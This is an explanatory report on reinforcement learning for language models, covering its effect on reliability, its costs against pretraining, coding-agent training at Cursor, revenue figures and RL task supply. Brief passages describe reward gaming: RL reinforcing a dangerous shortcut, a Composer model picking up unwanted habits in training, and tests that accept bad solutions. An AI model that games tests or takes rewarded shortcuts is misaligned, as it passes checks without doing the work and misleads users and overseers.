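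For 16 of the 20 models, the starting model nearly always finished its answer within the length limit used in training. Reliability rose in all 16, by an average of 3.2 points on physics, while finishing more often added 0.2 points. To see what had changed, Yang took problems that a starting model solved in only one to four of eight attempts, and had a language model identify the step that made the RL-trained model's answer right. In all 26 cases where it found one, the starting model had also written that step in at least one attempt. In 17 of them, the starting model's wrong attempts contained the step but did not carry it through.

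Greater reach added at most 2.1 points on any of the four problem sets. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL-trained model had solved. When the models tried again, most were no longer solved only by the RL-trained model. Others had counted as exceptions only because of the form of the answer. Five were real exceptions, two of them from ProRL v2.

These results support Yue and colleagues, but Yang's definition of reach is strict. If the starting model never got a problem right and ran out of tokens even once in eight attempts, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third for those with tight token limits. Even with 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved fewer than half of the ones that RL-trained models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved would raise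 ProRL v2's reach from zero to 6.7 points, though no other model's reach would exceed 2 points. The tests also left out logic puzzles, where NVIDIA's long training run had gained most. The study is a preprint by one researcher, who relied on a language model for much of the reading.

The starting models matter even more for a developer that relies mostly on imitation. Thirteen of the 20 starting models had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, so they may already have had whatever abilities R1 gained through RL. Yang measured what a second round of RL adds, which could be much less than the first round added.

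Size is the other large gap in the evidence. The biggest models in Yue's and Yang's comparisons have 32 billion parameters, and Yue's own runs lasted up to 450 steps. R1-Zero is about twenty times as large as those models, and DeepSeek trained it for more than twenty times as many steps as Yue's longest run. A longer run over more problems gives rare successes more chances to occur, and RL can then build on them. But Yang found almost no relation between reach and training length across runs of 50 to 4,380 steps. Four of the five largest models did show more reach than any smaller one, but for the 32-billion-parameter model most of this disappeared under a more lenient grader. Results from these models are not a safe guide to whether RL creates new abilities in commercial ones.

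### Sampling in place of training

If RL mostly adds reliability, a developer that relies mostly on imitation could let its model try many times and return the best attempt. In the example at the start of this section, the base model needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, and the RL-trained model needs 4. If the attempts are equally long, the base model uses about fifteen times as much computation on every request, whereas the developer does RL training only once.

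Pass@k also assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the successful attempt. Yue and colleagues say they use it to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical usefulness. A programmer with good tests has such a checker, but someone who asks for legal advice or an explanation of a symptom usually doesn't, so 59 answers would be less useful to them than one.

Majority voting needs no checker, but it only works if the right answer is the most common one. If a model gives the right answer to a question 5% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time, a vote over a thousand attempts will almost certainly pick a wrong answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, the same vote will almost certainly pick the right one. Voting helped o1 on AIME, where it was already right on most attempts.

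Power sampling is a more promising substitute. It samples from the base model in a way that favours whole answers the model already assigns a high probability, so it needs no training or checker. Yang cites work by Karan and Du (2025) in which it reproduced much of RL's gain. However, it requires extra computation on every request and can only help where the model's most likely answers tend to be right.

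Repeated attempts are also harder to arrange for an agent. A developer can run a hundred versions of a program in isolation and keep one, but if an agent sends emails or changes a live database, the developer needs a copy of the systems it acts on and must reset that copy after each try.

A developer with a reliable checker already has the main ingredient of outcome-based RL. Fine-tuning the model on the attempts that pass is effectively RL, so to stay with imitation, the developer would have to use the checker only to pick an answer for each request and never train the model on the results. This has some safety benefit, because picking one of $n$ attempts can make any particular answer at most $n$ times as likely as it would be in a single attempt. With 100 attempts, a dangerous shortcut that the base model takes once in a million tries would appear at most once in 10,000 requests, even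 if the checker always selected it. RL that rewarded the same shortcut could keep reinforcing it until the model took it nearly every time.

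## Why did developers spend on reinforcement learning rather than only on more pretraining?

Making a model more reliable can be the best use of a developer's next dollar, even if it adds no new abilities. The main alternative to RL was a larger pretraining run, which had become very expensive by 2024, while RL still cost little.

### The trouble with GPT-4.5

OpenAI used to train each whole-numbered generation of GPT with about 100 times the computation of the one before, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing. With GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI aimed for a further tenfold increase. No single cluster of processors was big enough, so OpenAI had to spread the training over several, according to its chief system architect, quoted in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*.

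The model was also expensive to use. Lockwood lists its price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $15 for GPT-4o. Despite the higher price, it was not clearly better at coding. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and regarded this as "a big disaster". That is an outsider's guess, but OpenAI did soon withdraw the model.

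This doesn't mean pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 could be better than GPT-4 and still be a poor investment if a smaller model with more RL did better at the work customers paid for. A shortage of text is a weaker explanation. Epoch AI says a limited supply of good text might slow future training runs, but doesn't give it as a reason for OpenAI's choice in 2025. OpenAI's pretraining has also improved a good deal since then.

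### A small budget to multiply

Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most developers used roughly 100 times as much computation for pretraining as for post-training, which covers every later stage. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pretraining budget would cost another $400 million, and tripling the post-training budget another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates that with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training improved the model at least as much as tripling pretraining.

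A developer could spend $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training and match the $202 million model. Epoch AI warns that this tenfold saving in pretraining is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark. The estimate also leaves out the cost of experiments. OpenAI's total spending on research computation rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so final training runs were only a small part of that spending.

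Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the same opportunity in a January 2025 essay quoted in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains", and that companies were rushing to raise their spending to hundreds of millions and then billions.

Developers could scale up RL with little added computation only while RL was a small share of the total. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by 9%. The next tenfold increase raises the total by 82%, and the one after that multiplies it by 5.5.

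OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose a smaller model for GPT-5 because every RL experiment on a large model takes more time and computation, and because it lacked enough suitable training tasks. OpenAI was also under pressure to release a new model soon, since Anthropic's models were ahead at coding. GPT-5 was probably the first generation of GPT to use less training computation than the model before it.

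### RL's share of the computation

Few developers have said how much computation they use for RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), gives the figure for DeepSeek, citing DeepSeek's own paper. xAI described its RL for Grok 4 when it released the model in July 2025, and Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reported the comparison with Grok 3. The highest share comes from *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), an announcement by Cursor, which makes a code editor. The table also includes outside estimates from Epoch AI and from *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026), by Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

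| Model | Computation for RL or post-training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 3.75% of pretraining | DeepSeek, via Khatri and colleagues |
| o3 | 10 times o1's | OpenAI's graph, as Epoch AI reads it |
| Grok 4 | 10 times Grok 3's | xAI, via Palazzolo |
| Composer 1.5 | More than pretraining | Cursor |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Under 1% of pretraining | Outside estimate from Nvidia's figures, Epoch AI |
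| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Probably under 5% of pretraining | Outside estimate, Kourabi and Patel |
| Qwen models, early 2026 | About 5% of pretraining | Outside estimate, Kourabi and Patel |

The developers' figures are less precise than they look. OpenAI did not explain what the horizontal axis of its o3 graph measured. Epoch AI infers that it was RL computation, because a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's computation already scored about 25% on AIME, which a barely pretrained model could not do. xAI said that it ran RL "at pretraining scale" on a cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but it gave no percentage. Cursor's statement covers all post-training, although the company says it built the model by scaling RL 20 times further on the same base. Cursor sells a coding tool and can concentrate on one kind of work, so its share is a poor guide to what the makers of general chatbots spend.

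Outside estimates can also be far off. Epoch AI cites Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's RL used about 2 trillion tokens and cost 20% as much as pretraining. But R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts, which would have come to about 210 billion tokens even if every one had run to the maximum length. R1 was a separate model with its own RL stages, but the tenfold difference suggests that Erdil's estimate was too high.

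A low share does not necessarily mean that RL contributed little to a model's abilities. Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as o1 with very little RL of its own, after fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek's budget therefore covered some of the RL behind those scores.

### The S-shaped curve

Before a company multiplies its RL budget by ten, it would like to know what it will get. Developers had long been able to predict the results of large pretraining runs from small ones, but had no equivalent for RL. Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to look for one. They trained models on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the share of attempts that succeeded on 1,000 similar problems kept out of training. The results followed this curve:

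$$R_C = R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_C$ is the success rate after an amount of computation $C$, and $R_0$ is the starting rate. $A$ is the ceiling the curve approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation that produces half the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B=2$, about the value for the team's final recipe, a run has made 20% of the possible gain at half $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times. Doubling again would add less than 5% of the possible gain.

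The team's largest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run closely predicted the second half. The method also worked on a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, where the team fitted a curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and predicted results up to 45,000.

The ceiling depended on the training recipe. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, $A$, from 0.52 to 0.61, while repeated runs differed by only about 0.02. Allowing longer answers slowed learning at first but also raised the ceiling. Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling. Some recipes that looked better in short runs fell behind in longer ones, so a company that relied on short runs to choose its method could easily choose the wrong one.

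The most useful result for a developer deciding between RL and pretraining is that Scout, the larger model, had a much higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter model and overtook it with a sixth of the RL computation. A developer whose RL gains are levelling off may therefore do better to start again from a larger pretrained model than to keep training the old one.

These ceilings apply to a particular model and set of problems, and new tasks could move them. They are also harder to measure than the formula suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before then a simpler law fits about as well:

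$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of computation and $B_{\text{lin}}$ sets the slope. Each doubling of computation adds the same number of points to the success rate, and the law has no ceiling, although a success rate cannot pass 100%. The paper found both laws reliable for mathematics up to about twice the computation used to fit them, and less reliable for coding and planning. That is enough to plan the next run, but it is weak evidence of the return on a budget a hundred times larger.

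### Ord's inefficiency argument

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that RL can keep delivering broad improvements. His paper *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model can learn per token processed in pretraining and per token generated in RL.

Pretraining gives the model the correct next token after every prediction. Picking one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes $\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6$ bits, which Ord rounds to 16. A model that predicts only from how common each token is would still learn about 11 bits per token. Later in training, the model can predict most of the text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain. As a rough check, he assumes GPT-4 has $10^{12}$ parameters, which can store about $3\times10^{13}$ bits, and was trained on $10^{13}$ tokens. This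 also gives 3 bits per token, though OpenAI has not confirmed the parameter count or the token count.

In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns at most one bit from a whole attempt. For a success rate $p$, the average information is

$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit when $p=0.5$ but only 0.08 bits when the model succeeds once in a hundred tries, or fails once in a hundred. A reasoning problem that takes 10,000 tokens therefore yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. For an agent that writes a million tokens before it finds out whether it succeeded, the gap is about 3 million. Longer tasks make it worse.

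Ord reconciles this with RL's obvious success by separating depth from breadth. Google DeepMind's game-playing systems became superhuman at Go or at single Atari games, but training on one Atari game usually made them worse at learning another. Pretraining, by contrast, taught models about fashion and Ming dynasty politics as a by-product. Ord expects RL to bring large gains in the fields developers choose to train, and fewer unexpected gains elsewhere. The evidence on R1 in the earlier sections fits this fairly well, since R1's gains closely followed what the grader measured.

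But bits are a poor measure of value, as Ord concedes. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a forum comment, whereas whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts revealed at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, or less than a megabyte. At Ord's 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of its pretraining contained more than 5 terabytes. Yet training on those attempts raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. So little information can help this much if the model already has most of the ability and needs only to learn which of its habits work.

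Ord's figures also give only the most a model could learn, and developers can raise that limit for RL. They can give partial credit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. They can also fine-tune a model on successful attempts, as DeepSeek did for R1 with about 600,000 reasoning samples, so that every token of a success that took a lot of compute to produce becomes a training target. Kourabi and Patel report that developers feed records of earlier RL runs back into later stages of training.

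In a companion essay, Ord estimates from OpenAI's results that ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens per answer. o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to match its performance, and o3 needed about three times as many as GPT-5. OpenAI has not disclosed how much RL GPT-5 had, so Ord is inferring the second tenfold increase, from o3 to GPT-5. Differences in the models' data and algorithms may also affect the comparison.

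Even if Ord's rate is right, whether more RL is worth the money depends on how much a developer already spends on it. Raising an RL budget from $1 million to $10 million is an easy decision if every later answer then needs a third as many tokens. For a developer already spending $1 billion, the same improvement would cost another $9 billion, and the developer might prefer to spend that on a better base model.

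### Pretraining returns

By 2026, developers were improving their base models again. Kourabi and Patel wrote in January that OpenAI had built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of its progress had come from post-training alone. They added that OpenAI had now fixed its pretraining problems, and that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had meanwhile gained a lot from larger pretraining runs. These claims come from an outside firm, but OpenAI later published data that partly support them.

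OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released data on the log-perplexity of the company's base models on 22 November 2026 (International Business Times, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric*, 2026). Log-perplexity is the cross-entropy loss that pretraining minimises, averaged per token. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that the loss on the company's internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that produced new results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

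In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees little change in the graph between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and steady improvement from GPT-5.3 onwards. The flat stretch would make sense if OpenAI had kept the same base model and put its effort into RL. But it may partly reflect a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens, made between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would hide some progress. Ord also suspects that the graph's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

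A lower loss does not prove that OpenAI's pretraining runs grew, since better methods can also reduce it. OpenAI attributes the steep improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and to a lesser extent to AI's help with the research. It also acknowledges that loss does not reflect reasoning, which greatly improves what a model can do. Pachocki describes pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and RL as one way to bring it out. Mowshowitz accepts that the mathematical results followed the better base model, but not that the lower loss necessarily caused them.

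Cursor followed a similar path on a smaller scale. A month after the release of Composer 1.5, Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* described how Cursor took the open model Kimi K2.5, pretrained it further on data weighted towards code, and then applied large-scale RL. The team found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after RL. By May, the company was working with SpaceXAI on a much larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total computation, according to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*.

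So developers kept scaling up imitation and added RL to it. A developer that gave up RL could still benefit from every advance in pretraining, but its rivals would benefit more, because a better base model also makes RL more effective.

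## Why do coding agents reward this kind of training commercially?

Coding agents, which are language models that work on software projects through tools, were the first large market for outcome-based RL. Sacra, a research firm, describes Anthropic's Claude Code as taking a task such as fixing a bug, reading and editing the project's files, running commands and tests, and handing over the changes for review. OpenAI sells a similar agent called Codex, and Cursor has put one into its code editor.

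### Why software came first

Programmers wrote automatic tests long before language models existed, so much of their work already had a verifiable reward that was easy to compute. A developer can also copy a whole project into an isolated container, let the agent break it, and throw the copy away, which isn't possible with a sales negotiation or a hospital ward.

The test also measures something close to what the customer is buying. In 2022 most of OpenAI's customers wanted writing and brainstorming, which no simple program could grade. Someone who asks a coding agent to fix a bug wants the bug gone, and will find out fairly soon whether it is. The test is still an imperfect measure, since a change can pass every test and be hard to maintain.

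Selling the product then helps a developer choose what to train on. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes a mix of RL tasks that follows the most common uses of Cursor's editor. Cursor also builds its internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions with the agent. Its requests have a median length of 390 characters, and the median solution changes 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public benchmarks of bug fixes.

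Slow tests had held this training back. DeepSeek did little RL on software repair for R1 because checking each attempt took too long. Cursor dealt with the delay by running attempts in parallel. In a passage Willison quotes, the company says training its first Composer model required hundreds of thousands of simultaneous coding environments.

### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a task takes $n$ steps, each step goes right with probability $s$, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The agent then succeeds with probability $s^n$.

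| Success per step | Success over 50 steps | Longest task finished at least half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 36% | 34 steps |
| 0.995 | 78% | 138 steps |
| 0.999 | 95% | 692 steps |

A chatbot user would hardly notice if reliability rose from 98% to 99.5%, but for a customer buying finished work, that difference at each step can determine whether an agent is worth using. Suppose each attempt at a 50-step task costs \$2 in computation and \$20 of a programmer's time to check, and the programmer could do the task alone for \$50. If the customer retries until an attempt succeeds, a finished task costs about \$60 on average at 98% reliability per step and about \$28 at 99.5%. Compared with having the programmer do the task, the customer loses about \$10 per task with the first agent and saves about \$22 with the second.

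An agent can also get there without making fewer mistakes, by repairing them. If it notices and fixes a wrong step with probability $c$, the chance of finishing becomes

$$\big(1-(1-s)(1-c)\big)^n.$$

With $s=0.98$ and $c=0.75$, this is $0.995^{50}$, or 78% again. An agent that errs on one step in fifty but repairs three errors in four does as well as one that errs on one step in two hundred and repairs nothing. The formula simplifies real tasks, where some errors are harmless, repairs take extra steps, and an agent that misreads the request at the start may get every later step wrong.

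Demonstrations are a poor way to teach such repairs. The public history of a software project consists mostly of finished changes, because programmers delete their wrong guesses before anyone else sees them. Even a complete recording of a programmer at work would show the programmer's mistakes, and a model makes different ones. Imitation therefore gives the model little guidance after its own errors, so they compound.

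In RL the model trains on its own attempts, so it encounters its mistakes as often as it makes them. If it edits the wrong file, sees a test fail, undoes the edit and then passes, the reward reinforces the whole attempt, including the repair. The reward also reinforces the wrong edit, because every token gets the same credit, but that edit will also appear in many failed attempts, which make it less likely. A developer could instead fine-tune on records of another model's repairs.

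### How Cursor trains Composer

Cursor has published much more about its training than OpenAI has about Codex or Anthropic about Claude Code. Kimi K2.5, the open model behind Cursor's Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32 billion of which are active for each token. Cursor gives it extra pretraining on code, then a short round of supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.

Each RL task consists of a request and a codebase in a container. The model can read and edit files, run commands, and search the codebase and the web. Cursor runs a second copy of its product's servers for training, so the tools behave almost as they do for customers. A proxy restricts what the model can reach on the internet. Training and the product share some costs because the platform that runs these containers also runs Cloud Agents, which carry out customers' tasks on remote machines. AI Engineer,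 which hosted a talk on the system, reports that Cursor developed the platform and Cloud Agents side by side.

The model makes several attempts at each task and never trains on the same task twice. As in GRPO, the algorithm compares each attempt with the others at the same task, but Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts are correct, but four score 0.99 instead of 1.00 because they are slightly wordier. The standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by it would give advantages of +1 and −1. Four successes and four failures would give the same advantages, so a trivial difference in style would train the model as hard as the difference between right and wrong.

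The reward covers correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with smaller rewards for coding style and communication. There are also penalties for annoying habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Effort costs something as well:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the penalty curve. Each additional unit of effort adds a penalty of $(1+kx)^{-q}$. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, that penalty is 0.5 when $x=3$ and 0.1 when $x=99$, so the model learns to use less effort on easy requests than on hard ones.

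Even with all this, the model began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and it sometimes used no tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such unwanted behaviour during training and adds rewards to correct it.

When a task is too long for the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, the model summarises its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so training favours summaries that keep the information needed later.

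The report gives these percentage scores, all measured with Cursor's own tools. SWE-bench Multilingual tests bug fixing in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench tests work on the command line.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

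Composer 2's headline result is a 25-point gain over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. That benchmark favors Composer 2, because Cursor wrote it from its own sessions and trained the model on the same tools. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 shows almost no gain over Kimi's self-reported score of 73.0. The Composer 2 report also doesn't separate the effect of the extra pretraining from that of the RL.

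The change from Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 better isolates the effect of RL, since Cursor described it as twenty times more RL on the same base model. Scores rose by 6 to 9 points, though some of that gain may have come from the self-written summaries that Composer 1.5 also introduced. Composer 2 then scored 17 points higher on CursorBench, but it had a new base model and more pretraining as well as more RL.

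Cursor's RL run adds some evidence to the dispute over whether RL creates abilities. The best result from several attempts improved along with the average, whereas in Yue and colleagues' tests it tended to stagnate or fall. Cursor takes this as a sign that the model could reach more correct solutions. That is plausible for long tasks, but the evidence comes from one company's run and its own evaluations.

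Outside tests suggest that the specialised training produced a competitive product. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5, the successor trained with the same recipe, came third on the Coding Agent Index, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, and second on cost per task. It sells for \$0.50 per million input tokens and \$2.50 per million output tokens.

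### What the products earn

Most published revenue figures for coding products are annualized run rates, often one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A run rate makes a fast-growing company look larger than its revenue over the past year does, and it can mislead if the month was not typical.

Anthropic opened Claude Code to the public in May 2025. Its annual revenue run rate had passed \$500 million by early September, according to a company statement in Banker's *Anthropic достигна оценка от 183 млрд. долара след ново финансиране* (2025). In December, Anthropic said the run rate was above \$1 billion, according to Карпова's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code*. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) reports about \$2.5 billion in February 2026, over \$6 billion at the end of March, over \$10 billion at the end of April and over \$14 billion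 in June, but gives no source for these figures.

Anthropic put its total run rate at \$14 billion in February, so Claude Code would have been about 18% of it. Coding's share of revenue must be higher, because other companies also buy access to Claude through the API for their coding tools.

Better evidence on the company as a whole comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a stock market listing, and from an amendment a week later. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports revenue of \$16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, up from \$1.16 billion a year earlier. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives the amendment's quarterly figures.

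| Period | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2026 (by subtraction) | \$4.73 billion | |
| April–June 2026 | \$11.56 billion | \$974 million profit |
| July–September 2026 | \$16.96 billion | \$567 million loss |

Revenue therefore grew by about 144% from the first quarter to the second, and by 47% from the second to the third.

Anthropic also gained many large customers. In September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least \$100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from more than 950 a year before. About 250 had brought in at least \$10 million. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of roughly 900%. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* explains that this means customers who spent \$100 a year earlier now spend about \$900, even after counting those who cut back or left.

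The most reliable of these figures is the \$4.59 billion that Anthropic reported for 2025, because US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for later quarters. The 2026 figures may be unaudited, but they come from a document for which the company is legally liable. The company sets its own definitions of customer counts and retention. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service.

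OpenAI's figures are harder to use. Reports in the autumn put its annualized revenue for September near \$70 billion, but a person familiar with the matter then told Reuters that it was almost \$50 billion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026). The higher number came mostly from an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting, which includes sales made through cloud companies.

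OpenAI's public milestones for Codex itself are user counts. Huxiu's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) reports growth from about 600,000 weekly users at the start of 2026 to more than 5 million in early June. In August the head of Codex confirmed 20 million, although CNBC obtained internal data showing about the same number for all of OpenAI's coding and office agents combined. These counts are a poor guide to revenue, because a weekly user may be an engineer at a large company or someone on a free allowance.

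### Did reinforcement learning earn the money?

Coding agents became much better and sold extremely well while developers were spending more on RL, but too much else changed in the same months to attribute the revenue to RL.

Codex is the clearest example. Huxiu's account of its recovery lists a stronger model, a new desktop app, the ability to operate a computer, lower costs for users and free allowances, all between February and June. The causes of the next surge are no easier to separate. 董 reports in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that use of OpenAI's agents grew 2.5-fold in a week after GPT-5.6 came out on 9 July. On the same day, OpenAI merged Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for office tasks. A few days later, OpenAI announced that its agents had passed 7 million weekly users. Within hours, Anthropic extended a promotional price and raised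 Claude Code's weekly usage limits by 50%, which suggests Anthropic thought price and limits mattered to customers.

Price cuts affect demand. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that, according to a source who spoke to Reuters, OpenAI told investors that cheaper small models had increased usage and that growth had sped up after the launch of GPT-6 Astra. Agents also use far more tokens than chat, so a customer who switches to agents can bring in more revenue even if the model is no better.

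Customers seem to care about quality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links Anthropic's slower third quarter to a period when users disliked several of its models and were impressed by a rival's new one. He also mentions trouble over data retention and a possible summer lull. Even if he is right about quality, that doesn't show how much of it came from RL, because a better base model also makes an agent more useful.

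A proper test of whether outcome-based RL increases revenue would be to sell two versions of an agent, one trained with it and one without, in the same product at the same price. Cursor came close with Composer 1 and 1.5, but its report compares their scores, not their sales. Without sales data, we have to reason from how agents work. Long tasks require very reliable steps and the ability to recover from mistakes. RL trains both, and customers pay for finished tasks, so RL was probably necessary for much of this revenue. We still don't know what fraction of it a less heavily trained agent would have earned.

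### More code and finished software

Revenue shows that customers expect agents to be useful, but they can be wrong about that for a while. The amount of code produced is an even weaker measure of value. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Anthropic said in its amended filing that each of its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as the 2024 average. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions in September.

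Anthropic's revenue per employee grew much less, at most 17-fold, as quarterly revenue reached 86 times that of late 2024 with more than five times as many employees. Revenue is a crude measure of finished software, and most of the increase had other causes, such as more computing capacity and more customers. Anthropic also reported that its internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026, but that figure measures how much the staff used Claude, not how much software they finished.

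Part of the gap is simple arithmetic. Suppose that writing code takes 40% of the work of releasing a piece of software, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing with users and fixing what breaks. If agents make the writing 45 times faster and change nothing else, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.6+0.4/45}\approx 1.6.$$

The extra code may even lengthen the other 60%, because somebody has to review it.

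Customers have begun to ask what they are getting for their money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. The survey covered AI in general, so it can't isolate the effect of coding agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' worry about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

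## Who supplies the training tasks, and what do they cost?

Pretraining can use text that already exists, but somebody has to build most RL tasks from scratch. Programmers had already written many of the tests that coding agents train on. An accountant's work rarely comes with such tests, so when developers extended RL to office jobs, they needed people to build the tasks. The most detailed public account of the trade in RL tasks is an interview study by Barber and Denain, which Epoch AI published around January 2026.

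### Inside an environment

An RL environment consists of a setting and the actions a model can take in it. A task adds an instruction and a grader. Suppliers often sell environments and tasks together, and people in the business don't always agree on the boundary between them.

A typical software task starts with a copy of a project at one point in its history, with a bug and some failing tests. The model gets a description of the bug and much the same tools as Cursor's Composer. When the model finishes, the grader runs the tests on the resulting code.

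Kourabi and Patel describe how SWE-rebench, a public collection of Python tasks, was built automatically. The process started with 450,000 pull requests, which are changes that programmers had proposed to public projects. A filter kept the accepted ones that explained the problem and added or changed tests. A language model then worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the tests before and after the programmer's own fix. At least one test had to fail before the fix, all the failing tests had to pass after it, and the fix could not break any other test. This left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one for every twenty pull requests.

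These checks show that a task has a solution and that a model can't pass by doing nothing, but the tests could still accept a bad solution.

An office task has the same parts but usually needs more human work. In one of Barber and Denain's examples, the starting state is an imitation of Excel containing raw data. The instruction is to make a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. An expert typically has to write the instruction and the solution. If several answers are acceptable, the expert can write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to score the result. The setting is easier to reuse, though, since one imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one.

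The task also has to be the right difficulty for the model, because under GRPO a model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts get the same score. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Even at a 2% pass rate, a model that makes 16 attempts at a time, as in R1-Zero's training, would fail all 16 and learn nothing 72% of the time.

If the model never passes a task, the task may be hard or broken. A second expert can settle this by solving the task without seeing the answer. One interviewee would include some tasks that the model always fails, because the model may start to solve them after training on easier ones. Once the model passes a task about 70% of the time, a developer might replace it with a harder one.

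### What buyers pay

The website price in this table comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the others from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| What the developer buys | Typical price |
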